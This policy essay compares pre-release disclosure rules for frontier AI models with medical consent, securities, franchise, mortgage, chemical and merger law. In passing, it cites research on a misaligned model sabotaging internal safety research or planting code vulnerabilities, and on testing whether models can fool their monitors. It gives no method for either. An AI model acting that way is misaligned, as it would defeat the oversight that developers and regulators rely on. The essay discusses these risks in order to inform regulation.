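# Content and Timing Standards for Disclosure Before Frontier AI Models Are Released

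## What a pre-release disclosure standard has to fix

A pre-release disclosure standard specifies what an AI developer must disclose about a model before release, to whom, and how far in advance. Release means the first time anyone outside the developer can use the model, even if access is limited to a few selected partners. Doctors and listed companies have worked under comparable rules for decades, but such rules are new for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers were voluntarily publishing system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards, before there was binding law.

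Suppose a developer plans to release a new model to the public next month. Its staff have tested the model for weeks and know a good deal about it that nobody else does. A regulator has to decide whether to ask questions, run its own tests or, if the law allows, stop the release. A business customer, such as an insurer, has to decide whether to let the model read its clients' claims. The maintainer of widely used software, perhaps a small library inside thousands of other programs, has to decide whether to set aside all other work to look for flaws in it, because from release day attackers can use the model to look for them too. A member of the public has to decide whether to use the model, and perhaps whether to support a stricter law.

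One document will not serve all four readers. The regulator needs detailed test results, including some that would be dangerous to publish. The insurer wants to know where the model goes wrong on work like its own. The maintainer may need to know only how good the model is at breaking code like hers and the date strangers will get access to it.

### Six elements

A disclosure standard needs a trigger, the fact that makes disclosure due. One candidate is training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to make a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as single additions or multiplications. The threshold in California's SB 53 is more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would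 need a little over three years to perform that many.

Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, which is harder to do for capability. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, points out that developers must be able to tell whether a rule applies to them before they have to comply with it, and that capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training. This is a serious objection to duties that begin before training, but a weaker one to a duty that begins before release, since by then the developer has had the chance to run capability evaluations. These test the model on tasks from a worrying field, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a program, and measure how often it succeeds. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a tester with better tools or more attempts might have got a higher score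 from the same model.

A planned release could trigger disclosure, but that trigger misses internal deployment, the developer's use of a model in its own work, which can cause harm before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) argues that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research inside a company could distort safety research or plant vulnerabilities in code.

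The recipient is the person or body the developer must inform. Charnock and colleagues propose giving high-level summaries to the public and the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. They argue that full public disclosure would show competitors how a company uses its models in its own work, and would help people (and models) get round its safeguards.

Content is the minimum that the disclosure must contain. For a frontier model, much of it concerns evaluations and safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that keep a capable model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for signs of misuse. Evaluations and safeguards should be disclosed together, because a score for computer hacking is hard to interpret without knowing whether the filters were on during the test.

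Lead time is the interval between when the recipient gets the information and the event it concerns. If the developer may not proceed during that interval, it is a waiting period. If the developer may publish as late as release, the disclosure is concurrent and the lead time is zero.

A standard also has to include a duty to update. Developers keep changing a model up to its release and often after it, so a document that was accurate when written can become wrong. For models in internal use, Charnock and colleagues suggest new benchmark scores at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

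Finally, the standard has to set the consequence of disclosing late or falsely. The National Law Review reports that under SB 53, a large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The fine for a single violation is therefore less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The developer may also face bad publicity, but a company with a launch date to meet could treat the fine alone as a small expense.

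### Notice, disclosure, access and approval

People often mean different things when they argue about what developers owe before release. Notice means announcing only that a release is coming and when. With notice alone, the maintainer can set aside time, but she won't know what to look for. Disclosure adds what the developer knows about the model. Access lets the recipient test the model directly, as in the federal government's thirty-day window under Executive Order 14409. Approval means the recipient can stop the release.

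A recipient who has only a developer's disclosure must rely on the developer's honesty and competence. SB 53 is meant to reduce that dependence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a design in which companies disclose the evidence behind their risk management and government bodies check the claims. According to the report, many governments are also likely to want confidence that a model has been properly tested for safety before they allow its deployment, which moves them from disclosure towards access and approval.

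The bills differ in how much power they give the government to stop a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which no advanced model could be released without the government's consent. Under the draft bill described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge.

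A stronger right does not automatically include the weaker ones, so a badly drafted law could grant approval without access, or access without disclosure. An official who could approve a release but had no access to the model would have to rely on the developer's word. Without disclosure, a tester with access would spend much of the available time repeating experiments that the developer's staff had run months earlier.

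### A fixed list or a test of materiality

Lawmakers can either list the items that must be disclosed or require disclosure of whatever a reasonable recipient would want to know before deciding. Lawyers call the second approach a materiality test. Two American judgments from the 1970s show how this test works and where it causes problems.

In February 1959, a Washington neurosurgeon, William Spence, operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk with back pain. Canterbury said Spence had not warned him of any risk. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence answered that it was no more serious than any other. She signed a consent form only after the operation was over. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he was paralysed from the waist down. At trial, Spence put the risk of paralysis from such operations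 at about one per cent.

Spence defended his silence by arguing that such warnings might frighten patients away from surgery they need. Most American courts at the time would have asked what doctors customarily told their patients. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that test because it would let the profession decide what patients had a right to know. The court also declined to require "full" disclosure, since no doctor can discuss every remote risk. Instead, it held that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant. Both probability and severity count, so even a very small chance of death or serious disablement may have to be disclosed. The court did not find Spence liable, but ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether a one per cent risk was enough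 to require disclosure.

Much of this reasoning applies to AI. Like a surgeon, a developer knows the risks better than anyone and has reason to worry that disclosing them will put people off. A standard that required only what other developers usually publish would bring back the rule of professional custom. But while a surgeon informs one patient he has met, a developer informs many recipients with different decisions to make, and a fact that is vital to a software maintainer may be unimportant to an insurer. A materiality test for AI therefore has to specify who counts as the reasonable recipient, because otherwise the developer will decide.

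In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with the opposite worry, that people will be given more information than they can absorb. National Industries had bought 34 per cent of TSC and placed five nominees on its board of ten. It then offered its own securities in exchange for TSC's assets. Northway, a shareholder, sued over omissions from the proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes. One omission concerned the warrants that made up part of the payment, which were rights to buy National's shares at a set price. The warrants were trading at $5.25, but the investment bank that had called the deal fair had valued them at about $3.50. The appeals court calculated that, at the bank's value, the premium for holders of TSC's common stock fell from 22 per cent to 2 per cent.

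The appeals court had found the omissions material because a reasonable shareholder "might" consider such facts important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers who feared liability for every omission would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It required instead a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The companies also argued that, at the share prices of early October, when they set the terms, the premium was 14 per cent even if the warrants were worth only $3.50. The Court left that dispute for a trial.

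By then more than six years had passed since the vote, and there was still no final ruling on what the proxy statement should have contained. A materiality test can cover facts that no lawmaker foresaw, but the discloser decides first what is material, and a court may correct that decision long afterwards.

The securities rules of the time combined a materiality test with a fixed list of items that TSC and National had to disclose, including the name of anyone who had recently acquired control of the company. Another rule required them to correct earlier statements that had become false. How many listed items to keep is still disputed. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, Atkins (2026), chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained that prescriptive items often produce immaterial information, and that an item which matters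 today may cease to matter as business changes. He was sympathetic to a "materiality overlay", which would let companies leave out listed items they judged immaterial. In November the SEC (2026) proposed to loosen its rules on executive pay along similar lines. Under the proposal, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules*, a company that reasonably concludes, in good faith, that round-the-clock security for its chief executive is part of the job would no longer report it as a perk.

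Such discretion does more harm in AI, where outsiders have few other ways to learn what a developer knows. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's published safety policy a grade of 50 per cent for sharing evaluation results. The developer said it aimed to share "relevant information" with governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability, but it alone would decide what was relevant. It did not commit to publishing its evaluation reports.

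A list is harder to evade, because the recipient can see when an answer is missing. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions, including how long the models run without human steering, what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tested the model's ability to fool its monitors. Lists do become outdated, as Atkins says. This one includes scores on two named benchmarks, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the best models may soon reach the top of the scale. A developer could also answer every question while omitting a new danger that none of them covers. A list backed by a materiality clause, roughly the arrangement that governed TSC's proxy statement, seems the better choice for frontier models, provided that the clause can only add items and never excuse a missing answer.

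### How much lead time is enough

Good content is of little use to someone who gets it too late. The least lead time that lets a recipient finish in time is a sum:

minimum lead time = reading time + checking time + time to act

The software maintainer in the earlier example might need 4 days to read the developer's document and work out which parts of her code it affects, 10 days to test for the flaws it suggests, and 21 days to write and ship the patches, for a total of 35 days (these figures are invented). If the developer publishes the document on the day it releases the model to the public, she is exposed for 35 days, during which anybody with the model can search for the same flaws. Publishing two weeks earlier would cut the exposure to 21 days. The real exposure could be shorter if her team can do some of the work in parallel, or longer because a patch protects nobody until users install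 it.

How long each step takes depends on the other elements of the standard. A vague document takes longer to read and check. Without access to the model, the maintainer may be unable to check some claims, however many days she has.

Not every recipient needs all of this time before release. The insurer can delay its decision, so disclosure at release does it little harm, unless its supplier swaps the new model into a product the insurer already uses. The maintainer needs the time before release because it cannot delay attackers. A regulator with the power of approval has to finish reading and checking before release, while it can still block the model.

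For the same reason, a rule that allows "concurrent" disclosure must specify which event the disclosure has to accompany. In *TSC*, the Supreme Court quoted a rule that allowed the proxy statement to arrive with the request for votes. The companies issued theirs on November 12, 1969, and the shareholders met on December 5, so disclosure concurrent with the request still came 23 days before the decision. If disclosure is instead concurrent with an AI model's release, a maintainer gets no advance notice.

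How much harm a late disclosure does also depends on the form of the release. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send it requests. If trouble appears, the developer can tighten the filters, block hacking requests until the patches are out, or withdraw the model. A developer can also publish the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, copy it, and retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer can delete its own copy but not the others, and a later correction, fine or court order won't stop those copies from working. With open weights, any reading, checking and patching meant to protect people from the first day therefore has to happen before release.

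## Waiting periods for buyers of franchises and home loans

Two American consumer rules set a fixed time between a disclosure and a large decision. A franchise buyer gets 14 calendar days to study the seller's document before signing or paying anything, and a person borrowing to buy a home gets three business days to review the final figures. Each rule protects an individual making a single decision, so the effect of the wait is easier to see than with an AI model.

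### The Franchise Rule

In a franchise, the buyer pays to run a business under the seller's trademark, with the seller's control or help. The seller, or franchisor, knows how its earlier outlets have done, while a new buyer may know only the brand. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, first made its Franchise Rule in 1979 to combat fraud in these sales. A paper from the International Franchise Association (2026) quotes the agency's aim of giving buyers "at least the minimum information needed to make an informed decision". The rule doesn't regulate the terms of the deal, so a franchisor may offer poor terms if it discloses them properly.

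The text in force in August 2026, in the eCFR's *Disclosure Requirements and Prohibitions Concerning Franchising* (2007), part of the federal government's online code of regulations, has 23 items. Grouped by subject, they are:

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Who is selling | 1 the franchisor, its parents, predecessors and affiliates; 2 its managers' business experience; 3 litigation; 4 bankruptcy |
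| What it costs | 5 initial fees; 6 other fees; 7 estimated initial investment; 10 financing |
| What each side must do | 8 restrictions on suppliers; 9 the franchisee's obligations; 11 the franchisor's assistance, advertising, computer systems and training; 12 territory; 15 the franchisee's duty to take part in running the business; 16 limits on what the franchisee may sell; 17 renewal, termination, transfer and disputes |
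| What the brand consists of | 13 trademarks; 14 patents, copyrights and trade secrets; 18 public figures who endorse it |
| How the business has done | 19 claims about financial performance; 20 outlets and franchisees; 21 financial statements |
| Papers | 22 contracts; 23 receipts |

The franchisor must answer every item, even if only to say that it doesn't apply. It may not add anything that the rule or state law doesn't call for, so the document can't include promotional videos. The rule also defines "disclose" as presenting all material facts in plain English, so each item has its own materiality test.

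Item 19 covers how much money an outlet makes. A franchisor may decline to give a figure, but it must state that it makes no claims about earnings and has authorised no employee to make them. If it gives past results, it needs written evidence, and it must disclose how many outlets the figure is based on and what percentage of them reached it. Item 20 helps the buyer check what the franchisor says. The franchisor must provide three years of openings, closures and transfers, contact details for current franchisees, and a name and telephone number for every franchisee who left in the last fiscal year. If franchisees have recently signed confidentiality clauses, it must warn the buyer that some of them may not be free to talk.

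Independent accountants must audit the financial statements in Item 21, except at start-ups. Nobody has to check the rest of the document before the buyer sees it, and the franchisor must print in bold type on the cover that no government agency has verified the document.

The buyer must have the document at least 14 calendar days before signing a binding agreement with the franchisor or paying it anything. According to Aaron Hall's *At What Point in The Sales Process Must a Franchisor Furnish*, a lawyer's guide to the rule, the count starts the day after delivery, so a buyer who receives the document on March 1 can sign on March 16 at the earliest. The buyer signs and dates a receipt, which the franchisor keeps for at least three years as evidence in case they later disagree about the delivery date.

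A separate rule covers changes to the contract. If the franchisor unilaterally makes a material change to the agreement attached to the document, it must give the buyer the new version at least seven calendar days before the buyer signs. Changes that arise from negotiations the buyer began don't start this waiting period. Without that exception, a buyer who negotiated a lower fee would have to wait another week to sign.

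The rule is looser about the other facts in the document, which can also go out of date. A franchisor has 120 days after its fiscal year ends to prepare a new edition. If its year ends on December 31, it may hand out an edition until late April 2026 with figures from the end of 2024, which are almost sixteen months old by then. It has to attach quarterly revisions for material changes, but bad news that emerges after the buyer receives the document doesn't restart the 14 days.

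The FTC accused Xponential Fitness, the franchisor of Club Pilates and other studio brands, of giving buyers an inaccurate disclosure document. According to Mondaq's *A $17 Million Wake-Up Call* (2026), the company told buyers that a studio would be running about six months after they signed, when studios typically took more than a year and some never opened. The FTC also alleged that Xponential had left out fraud suits against its chief executive, a senior executive's bankruptcy, and some of the franchisees who had ceased operating. In March 2026 the company settled for $17 million, the most the FTC has ever returned to franchisees. The fixed list of disclosures helped the FTC, since each alleged failing corresponds to a numbered item, but it was less help to buyers, who had already committed their money. A careful buyer might have used the 14 days to search court records, but only if they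 suspected that something was missing.

### The Closing Disclosure and its restart rule

Mortgage figures can change from day to day, so the rule for home loans has to deal with late changes more strictly. A lender sends a Loan Estimate within three business days of receiving a borrower's basic details. Limits called tolerances then restrict how much the lender can raise certain charges unless circumstances change. Later the lender sends a Closing Disclosure with the final terms and costs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which wrote the rule, designed the two forms to match so that borrowers could compare estimated and actual costs, according to its *Integrated Mortgage Disclosures Under the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act* (2020). Under the older law, a borrower might not see the statement of settlement costs until the closing, when borrowers normally sign for the loan.

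Since October 2015, borrowers have had to receive the Closing Disclosure at least three business days before they become bound by the loan. A borrower who gets it on Monday can close on Thursday. Most later corrections may arrive as late as the closing itself, but The Fund's *TILA-RESPA Integrated Disclosure FAQs*, a guide to the rule, lists three changes that start the three days again:

- The annual percentage rate (APR), which expresses the yearly cost of the loan with interest and some fees, becomes inaccurate.
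- The description of the loan product becomes inaccurate, for instance because a fixed rate has become an adjustable one.
- The lender adds a prepayment penalty, a charge for paying off the loan early.

The margin for the APR is one-eighth of a percentage point for most loans and a quarter of a point for loans with irregular payments, according to *May a Borrower Waive His/Her Right to View Closing Disclosure*, from ALTA, a trade association for the title-insurance industry. Suppose a lender discloses an APR of 6.50 per cent on an ordinary loan. If the APR rises to 6.60 per cent, the borrower gets a corrected form and can close on the planned day, but a rise to 6.70 per cent gives the borrower three more business days.

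The restart deals with information that goes out of date between disclosure and decision. Without it, a lender could meet the deadline with attractive figures and then present worse ones at closing, when the borrower has already arranged to move. But if every correction restarted the wait, a misspelt name could delay the move. ALTA reports that the CFPB listened to its concerns about delays and limited the list of changes that restart the wait. The three that remain affect the loan's cost, its type and the cost of paying it off early. A closing cost that isn't part of the APR can still rise without giving the borrower more time.

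The CFPB may change this rule. In March 2026, Executive Order 14393 directed it to consider replacing its timing rules with a "materiality-based standard", according to Mondaq's *CFPB Issues RFI On TRID Rule, Rescission And Reverse Mortgages* (2026). The CFPB asked for comments in July, but this did not change lenders' current duties, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Seeks Comment on Changes to Mortgage Disclosure and Rescission Requirements* (2026). The comment period ended on August 10, and the next day Cueto (2026), in *Debate around CFPB's proposed mortgage disclosure rule changes rumbles on*, described closing timelines as still under review. The current list is already a kind of materiality standard, in which the CFPB decided in advance which changes matter. An open-ended standard could let the lender decide, days before a closing that it wants to go ahead.

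### Whether the forms improve decisions

Before finishing the mortgage rule, the CFPB ran a controlled study of the forms in May and June 2013. The sample was about 850 consumers, according to the rule's preamble. About half answered questions using the old forms, and the rest used a preliminary version of the new ones. The questions tested whether they could find loan terms, compare offers, and spot changes between estimated and final costs. People with the old forms answered 59.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 76.2 per cent for people with the new ones. The difference was statistically significant and held for both experienced and inexperienced borrowers.

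That is a large effect for a redesign, though people with the new forms still got almost a quarter of the answers wrong with the form in front of them. The study compared the new forms with the old ones, so it doesn't show how much better either is than no disclosure. Participants also answered the questions in a test setting, so the result doesn't show whether three days is long enough, or whether tired people in the middle of a house move read the form at all.

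In a national survey reported in the CFPB's 2020 assessment, borrowers who took out mortgages after the rule were more likely than earlier borrowers to have asked their lender questions and to have sought a change in the loan or closing. They were less likely to say they were rushed at closing. They were also more likely to have applied to more than one lender, although most still applied for only one mortgage. Much of the hoped-for saving depends on shopping around. In 2008 the US housing department predicted that an earlier reform would save $518 to $670 per loan, mainly because borrowers would shop more efficiently.

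Other results were worse. After the rule, borrowers were more likely to report that their loan terms had changed by closing, which could mean that more terms changed or that more people noticed. Among borrowers who had an adjustable-rate mortgage according to administrative records, those who borrowed after the rule were less likely to say they had one when asked. Loan officers told the CFPB that customers found the new forms harder to understand. None of this is strong evidence in either direction, because the national survey shows only correlations and the loan officers were volunteers recalling events from at least four years earlier. The CFPB called the evidence on understanding "mixed, but leans positive".

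The wait seems to have done little lasting harm to the market. Closing times for home purchases lengthened by about 13 per cent but returned to normal within two years. The typical lender reported a one-time cost of $146 per mortgage made in 2015, about 2 per cent of the average cost of making one. Companies that conduct closings reported a further $100 per closing in ongoing costs, though the CFPB had expected almost none. The agency could not obtain the data for a full cost-benefit analysis, so it is not known whether the rule's benefits exceeded its costs.

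A disclosure can also make decisions worse. In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004), FTC economists James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo tested a proposed disclosure of mortgage brokers' pay in a controlled experiment with more than 500 recent mortgage customers. The disclosure led a significant proportion of them to choose the more expensive loan. It biased them against brokers even when a broker's loan cost no more than a direct lender's, because the direct lender had no equivalent figure to disclose. An AI developer that publishes an alarming test result could likewise look worse than a rival that never ran the test, which is a reason to make all developers report on the same items.

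### The objection that nobody reads them

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails and that better forms won't fix it. Disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read, understand and use it. If, hypothetically, half of all buyers read a form, half of those understood it, and half of those acted on it, only one buyer in eight would benefit.

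Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that most people sensibly drop out early. Describing a complicated choice takes a long document, and a short one leaves out things that matter. People also receive many other forms, so a disclosure that would be worth reading by itself may not be worth reading as one of dozens. They add that lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, and so use it where a stronger rule is needed.

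The CFPB's experiment is only a partial answer. It shows that a form's design can improve understanding among people who have agreed to answer questions about it. The confusion over adjustable rates suggests that borrowers can still misunderstand a lot outside a test.

A common reply is that a lawyer, an accountant or a consumer group can read the document for ordinary buyers. The FTC relies partly on this. The franchisor must use the cover to advise buyers to show the document to an adviser, and 14 days is long enough to find one. Three business days is much tighter for a mortgage borrower who doesn't already have a lawyer. A document written for advisers also needn't be short, because they can use details that would overwhelm most buyers, such as three years of audited accounts.

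But intermediaries cost money and may have interests of their own. After the mortgage rule took effect, borrowers became more likely to use a closing agent recommended by their lender, broker or estate agent, and less likely to look for one themselves. The Franchise Rule forbids sellers to falsely present someone as an independent source of information about the franchise. It also exempts sales to some of the buyers best able to hire experts, including companies with at least five years in business and a net worth of at least $7,348,000. The rule therefore mainly protects buyers who are less able to hire experts, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect these buyers to benefit least from it.

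The objection is weaker for some readers of AI disclosures. Regulators employ people to read them, and security researchers and journalists can explain a system card to people who will never open it. The objection remains strong for the maintainer of a small software library, who may have no staff and might receive documents from every frontier developer several times a year. The maintainer needs a short warning, with the full test results available to anyone who can help.

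### What carries over to an AI release

The Franchise Rule's treatment of sales claims would work well for AI models. A similar rule could require a developer that claimed its model refuses dangerous requests to state how many requests the testers tried and what percentage the model refused. A provision based on Item 20 could also require the developer to name the outside testers and disclose any agreement that stops them from talking. Both requirements would help readers who have no access to the model.

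The restart rule would be useful too, because developers keep changing their models up to release. The three mortgage triggers have plausible equivalents: a rise in a dangerous capability beyond a stated margin, a weakening of the safeguards, or a move to a riskier form of release, such as publishing the weights of a model that the developer had planned to keep on its own servers. The margin would have to be much wider than an eighth of a point. If a model has a 40 per cent chance of solving each of 100 hacking tasks, chance alone will typically move its score by about five points either way. A developer that strengthens a filter in the last week should not have to wait again, for the same reason that a franchise buyer who negotiates a better contract doesn't. (The European Union's code of practice deals with later changes through updates to the developer's Model Report.)

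The lengths of these waiting periods don't carry over to AI model releases, because the maintainer can't extend her wait. The 14 days for franchises are a minimum, so a buyer who needs a month to check the figures can take a month, and nothing happens until the buyer signs.

The most important difference is that a buyer can walk away. Backing out three days before closing may be expensive for a home buyer, who has set a moving date and may lose a deposit, but she can still refuse to sign. A software maintainer can't protect herself from a model release by declining to use the model, because attackers can still use it to attack her code.

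Some borrowers and buyers can also cancel after they have signed. Many refinancing borrowers have three business days after closing to do so. In the Canadian provinces with franchise laws, a buyer who received a deficient disclosure document may be able to cancel the contract up to two years later and recover the investment. A similar right to cancel would not recall model weights that people had already downloaded. If the waiting period is too short for the maintainer to finish her patches, she depends on someone else to stop the release. Merger law and chemical law give regulators that power.

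## Notices that start a regulator's clock for chemicals and mergers

A company that wants to make a new chemical in the United States must first notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and companies planning a large merger must notify two federal competition agencies. Each filing starts a waiting period, and the agency is supposed to act before it ends. If the agency misses that deadline, the merger may go ahead, but the chemical has to stay off the market.

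### The premanufacture notice

Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires anyone who plans to manufacture a new chemical to send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand. EPA says it can ask for the chemical's identity, production volume, byproducts, uses, environmental releases, disposal and human exposure, and any existing test data.

A company generally doesn't have to run new tests before it files, so one that has never studied a chemical's toxicity has no results to send. But if EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation at the end of its review, the U.S. Code requires it to issue an order prohibiting or limiting the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk. A company therefore gains little by not testing. An AI law that asked only for the results of tests a developer had already run would need a similar provision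 to avoid rewarding developers for not testing.

The 90 days begin only when EPA accepts the notice as complete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *New Chemicals Program* (2025) that EPA staff screen each notice within one to three days of receiving it. One manufacturer told GAO that it had spent six weeks dealing with errors in the agency's filing software before EPA considered its notice complete.

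GAO divides the process into 13 steps. Chemists check whether the substance is new. Other specialists estimate how it moves and breaks down in the environment, how it might harm fish or people, how much of it factories will release, and how much workers and consumers will encounter. Some of this work can overlap, but the assessors can't calculate the risks until the exposure estimates are complete. A case manager then discusses the results with the company and, if necessary, works out conditions for making the chemical safely.

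EPA must end its review with a finding. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may start production at once, even if some of the 90 days remain. EPA must act to control the chemical if it finds any of the following:

- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk.
- It may present one, and EPA lacks the information to be sure.
- EPA has too little information to evaluate it.
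- The company will make it in large quantities, and substantial amounts may reach people or the environment.

An order can require protective equipment for workers, more testing, or limits on what a factory releases into water. EPA rarely refuses a chemical outright. In fiscal year 2024, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency allowed 40 chemicals without restrictions and 132 with them. It blocked ten, at least until the companies supplied more information, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those orders. Companies withdrew another 34 notices.

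EPA may extend the review for good cause by up to 90 more days in total, but it must give its reasons, and the company can challenge the extension in court. A company can also agree to suspend the review period, for instance while it negotiates the terms of an order, so a review can run past 180 days without EPA formally missing a deadline. A rule that EPA announced in December 2024 allows informal suspensions of up to 30 days instead of 15, according to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm specialising in chemicals.

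### The 2016 amendment and the queue

Before 2016 a company could send its notice, wait 90 days and start production unless EPA intervened. EPA made findings on about 20 per cent of notices and dropped the rest from review. In June 2016 Congress amended the law to require a finding on every notice, which by EPA's estimate increased its workload about fivefold, but kept the review period at 90 days. If EPA misses that deadline, it must refund the company's fee unless the company caused the delay. EPA must still make a finding, and the company cannot start production until it does.

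About 115 valid notices were still within their 90-day review period when the amendment took effect. EPA (2016) reports that it reviewed them again under the new requirements and decided them all before the deadline. But GAO (2023) found that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10 per cent of the time in the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022.

On July 1, 2025, EPA had 436 notices pending. If a queue is roughly steady, its size gives an estimate of the average wait:

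average time under review = cases pending ÷ cases finished per year

EPA finished 216 cases in fiscal 2024, counting withdrawals, so the average case takes about two years. This estimate is rough because a few very old cases can raise the average and companies are responsible for some of the time. But EPA received 192 notices that year, and to finish them in 90 days on average, it could have had only about 47 cases open at once.

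The queue has not shortened since. EPA received 154 premanufacture notices in fiscal 2025 and completed 135, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C's 2026 Forecast For U.S. Federal And International Chemical Regulatory Policy* (2026). The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counted 453 chemicals under review as of May 28, 2026. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had been waiting for more than a year. The council, which lobbies for the chemical industry, gives slightly lower totals elsewhere on the same page. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) put the backlog of all section 5 submissions, apparently including exemption requests, at 571 on June 1, down from 584 in January.

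The industry blames EPA for the delays, while the Environmental Defense Fund's *Myths and facts on TSCA's case review and reauthorization timelines* points to reviews that are waiting for companies to act. The figures from July 2025 partly support each side. Of the 436 cases, 145 were waiting for companies, which had to provide more information in 59 and sign an order in 86. The other two-thirds were with EPA.

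EPA also repeats some of its work. Of the 258 risk assessments it completed between October 2024 and March 2025, 80 were what it calls rework, which includes assessing information that a company sent after filing. EPA staff can catch a missing answer in the initial screening, but they can't tell then whether an answer will satisfy a toxicologist months later.

Staffing is a large part of the problem. GAO linked missed deadlines to EPA's difficulty recruiting and keeping staff. According to Bergeson & Campbell, every division of the office that reviews chemicals lost its director, its deputy director or both in 2025. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) lists resource constraints and strict statutory deadlines among the obstacles to protecting people from chemical risks.

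EPA can work faster when it concentrates on one kind of case. EPA (2025) reported in August that it had raised its output of risk assessments for low-volume chemicals, which qualify for a shorter review, from 15 a month to 53. But the queue of full notices didn't shrink. Early in 2026, House and Senate committees published drafts that would limit suspensions of the review period, according to Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound* (2026), and extend EPA's authority to collect fees, which was due to expire on September 30. Limiting suspensions would make the deadline stricter, so unless EPA also added reviewers, it would have to decide more cases on weaker evidence or miss more deadlines.

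Delay can harm safety as well as business. Of 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed, 16 said they had experienced delays, and 11 said the process had harmed relations with customers. Six said it gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but the last complaint is relevant to the case for long reviews, because an older chemical that stays on sale may be more dangerous than the one EPA is reviewing.

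### Premerger notification

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, also from 1976, requires both the buyer and the seller in a merger above a certain size to file a form with the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Before the Act, the government might learn of a merger only after the companies had combined their factories and staff, which made them hard to separate.

The form covers the companies' businesses and revenues. The companies must also submit the studies their officers and directors used to judge how the deal would affect competition. These studies are useful because the companies wrote them to make a business decision, often before anyone was thinking about a regulator's response.

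The basic waiting period is 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers to buy shares directly from shareholders. In an ordinary deal, the waiting period begins only when both companies have submitted complete filings, so a seller that leaves out a document delays the buyer too. The agencies can end the wait early if they see no problem. They suspended these early terminations in February 2021, citing a high volume of filings, and the FTC resumed them four years later.

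If 30 days isn't enough, the agency reviewing the deal can make a "second request" for more documents and data before the period ends. The companies then can't close until 30 days after both have substantially complied, and gathering the material often takes months. The agencies usually make second requests in only 2% to 3% of deals. A buyer can also give the agency more time by withdrawing its filing and resubmitting it, which starts a new 30-day period. Many buyers prefer this to a second request.

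When the waiting period expires, the companies may close the deal. To stop them, the agency has to ask a federal judge for an injunction. It can still sue after the merger, but winning is harder. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 to undo the purchase, and lost in November 2025.

In August 2021, during the surge in filings, the FTC began sending letters to some companies whose waiting periods were about to expire. It warned them that its investigation was still open and that they would close their deals at their own risk. The letters could not stop a deal. The FTC couldn't finish every review in time, so it tried to make companies less confident about closing, which the law allowed them to do once the waiting period ended.

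### The longer form and the courts

In October 2024 the FTC voted 5–0 for the first major overhaul of the HSR form in the Act's history, according to Fenwick's *New HSR Rules Remain for Now* (2026). The new form, in use from February 10, 2025, required companies to produce more documents and write new narrative explanations, for instance of where their businesses competed. The FTC estimated that preparing a filing would take 105 hours on average, up from 37. The extra work ranged from about 10 hours for the simplest filings to 121 for buyers whose businesses overlapped with the seller's.

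The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and on February 12, 2026, Jeremy Kernodle, a federal judge in Texas, threw out the new form. According to Milbank's *HSR Re-Form* (2026), he ruled that the FTC had exceeded its authority because the form was not "necessary and appropriate" for enforcing the antitrust laws, and that the rulemaking was arbitrary and capricious. An appeals court let the FTC keep using the new form for a few weeks, then refused a longer stay on March 19. The FTC immediately returned to the old form, which will apply while the appeal proceeds, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026).

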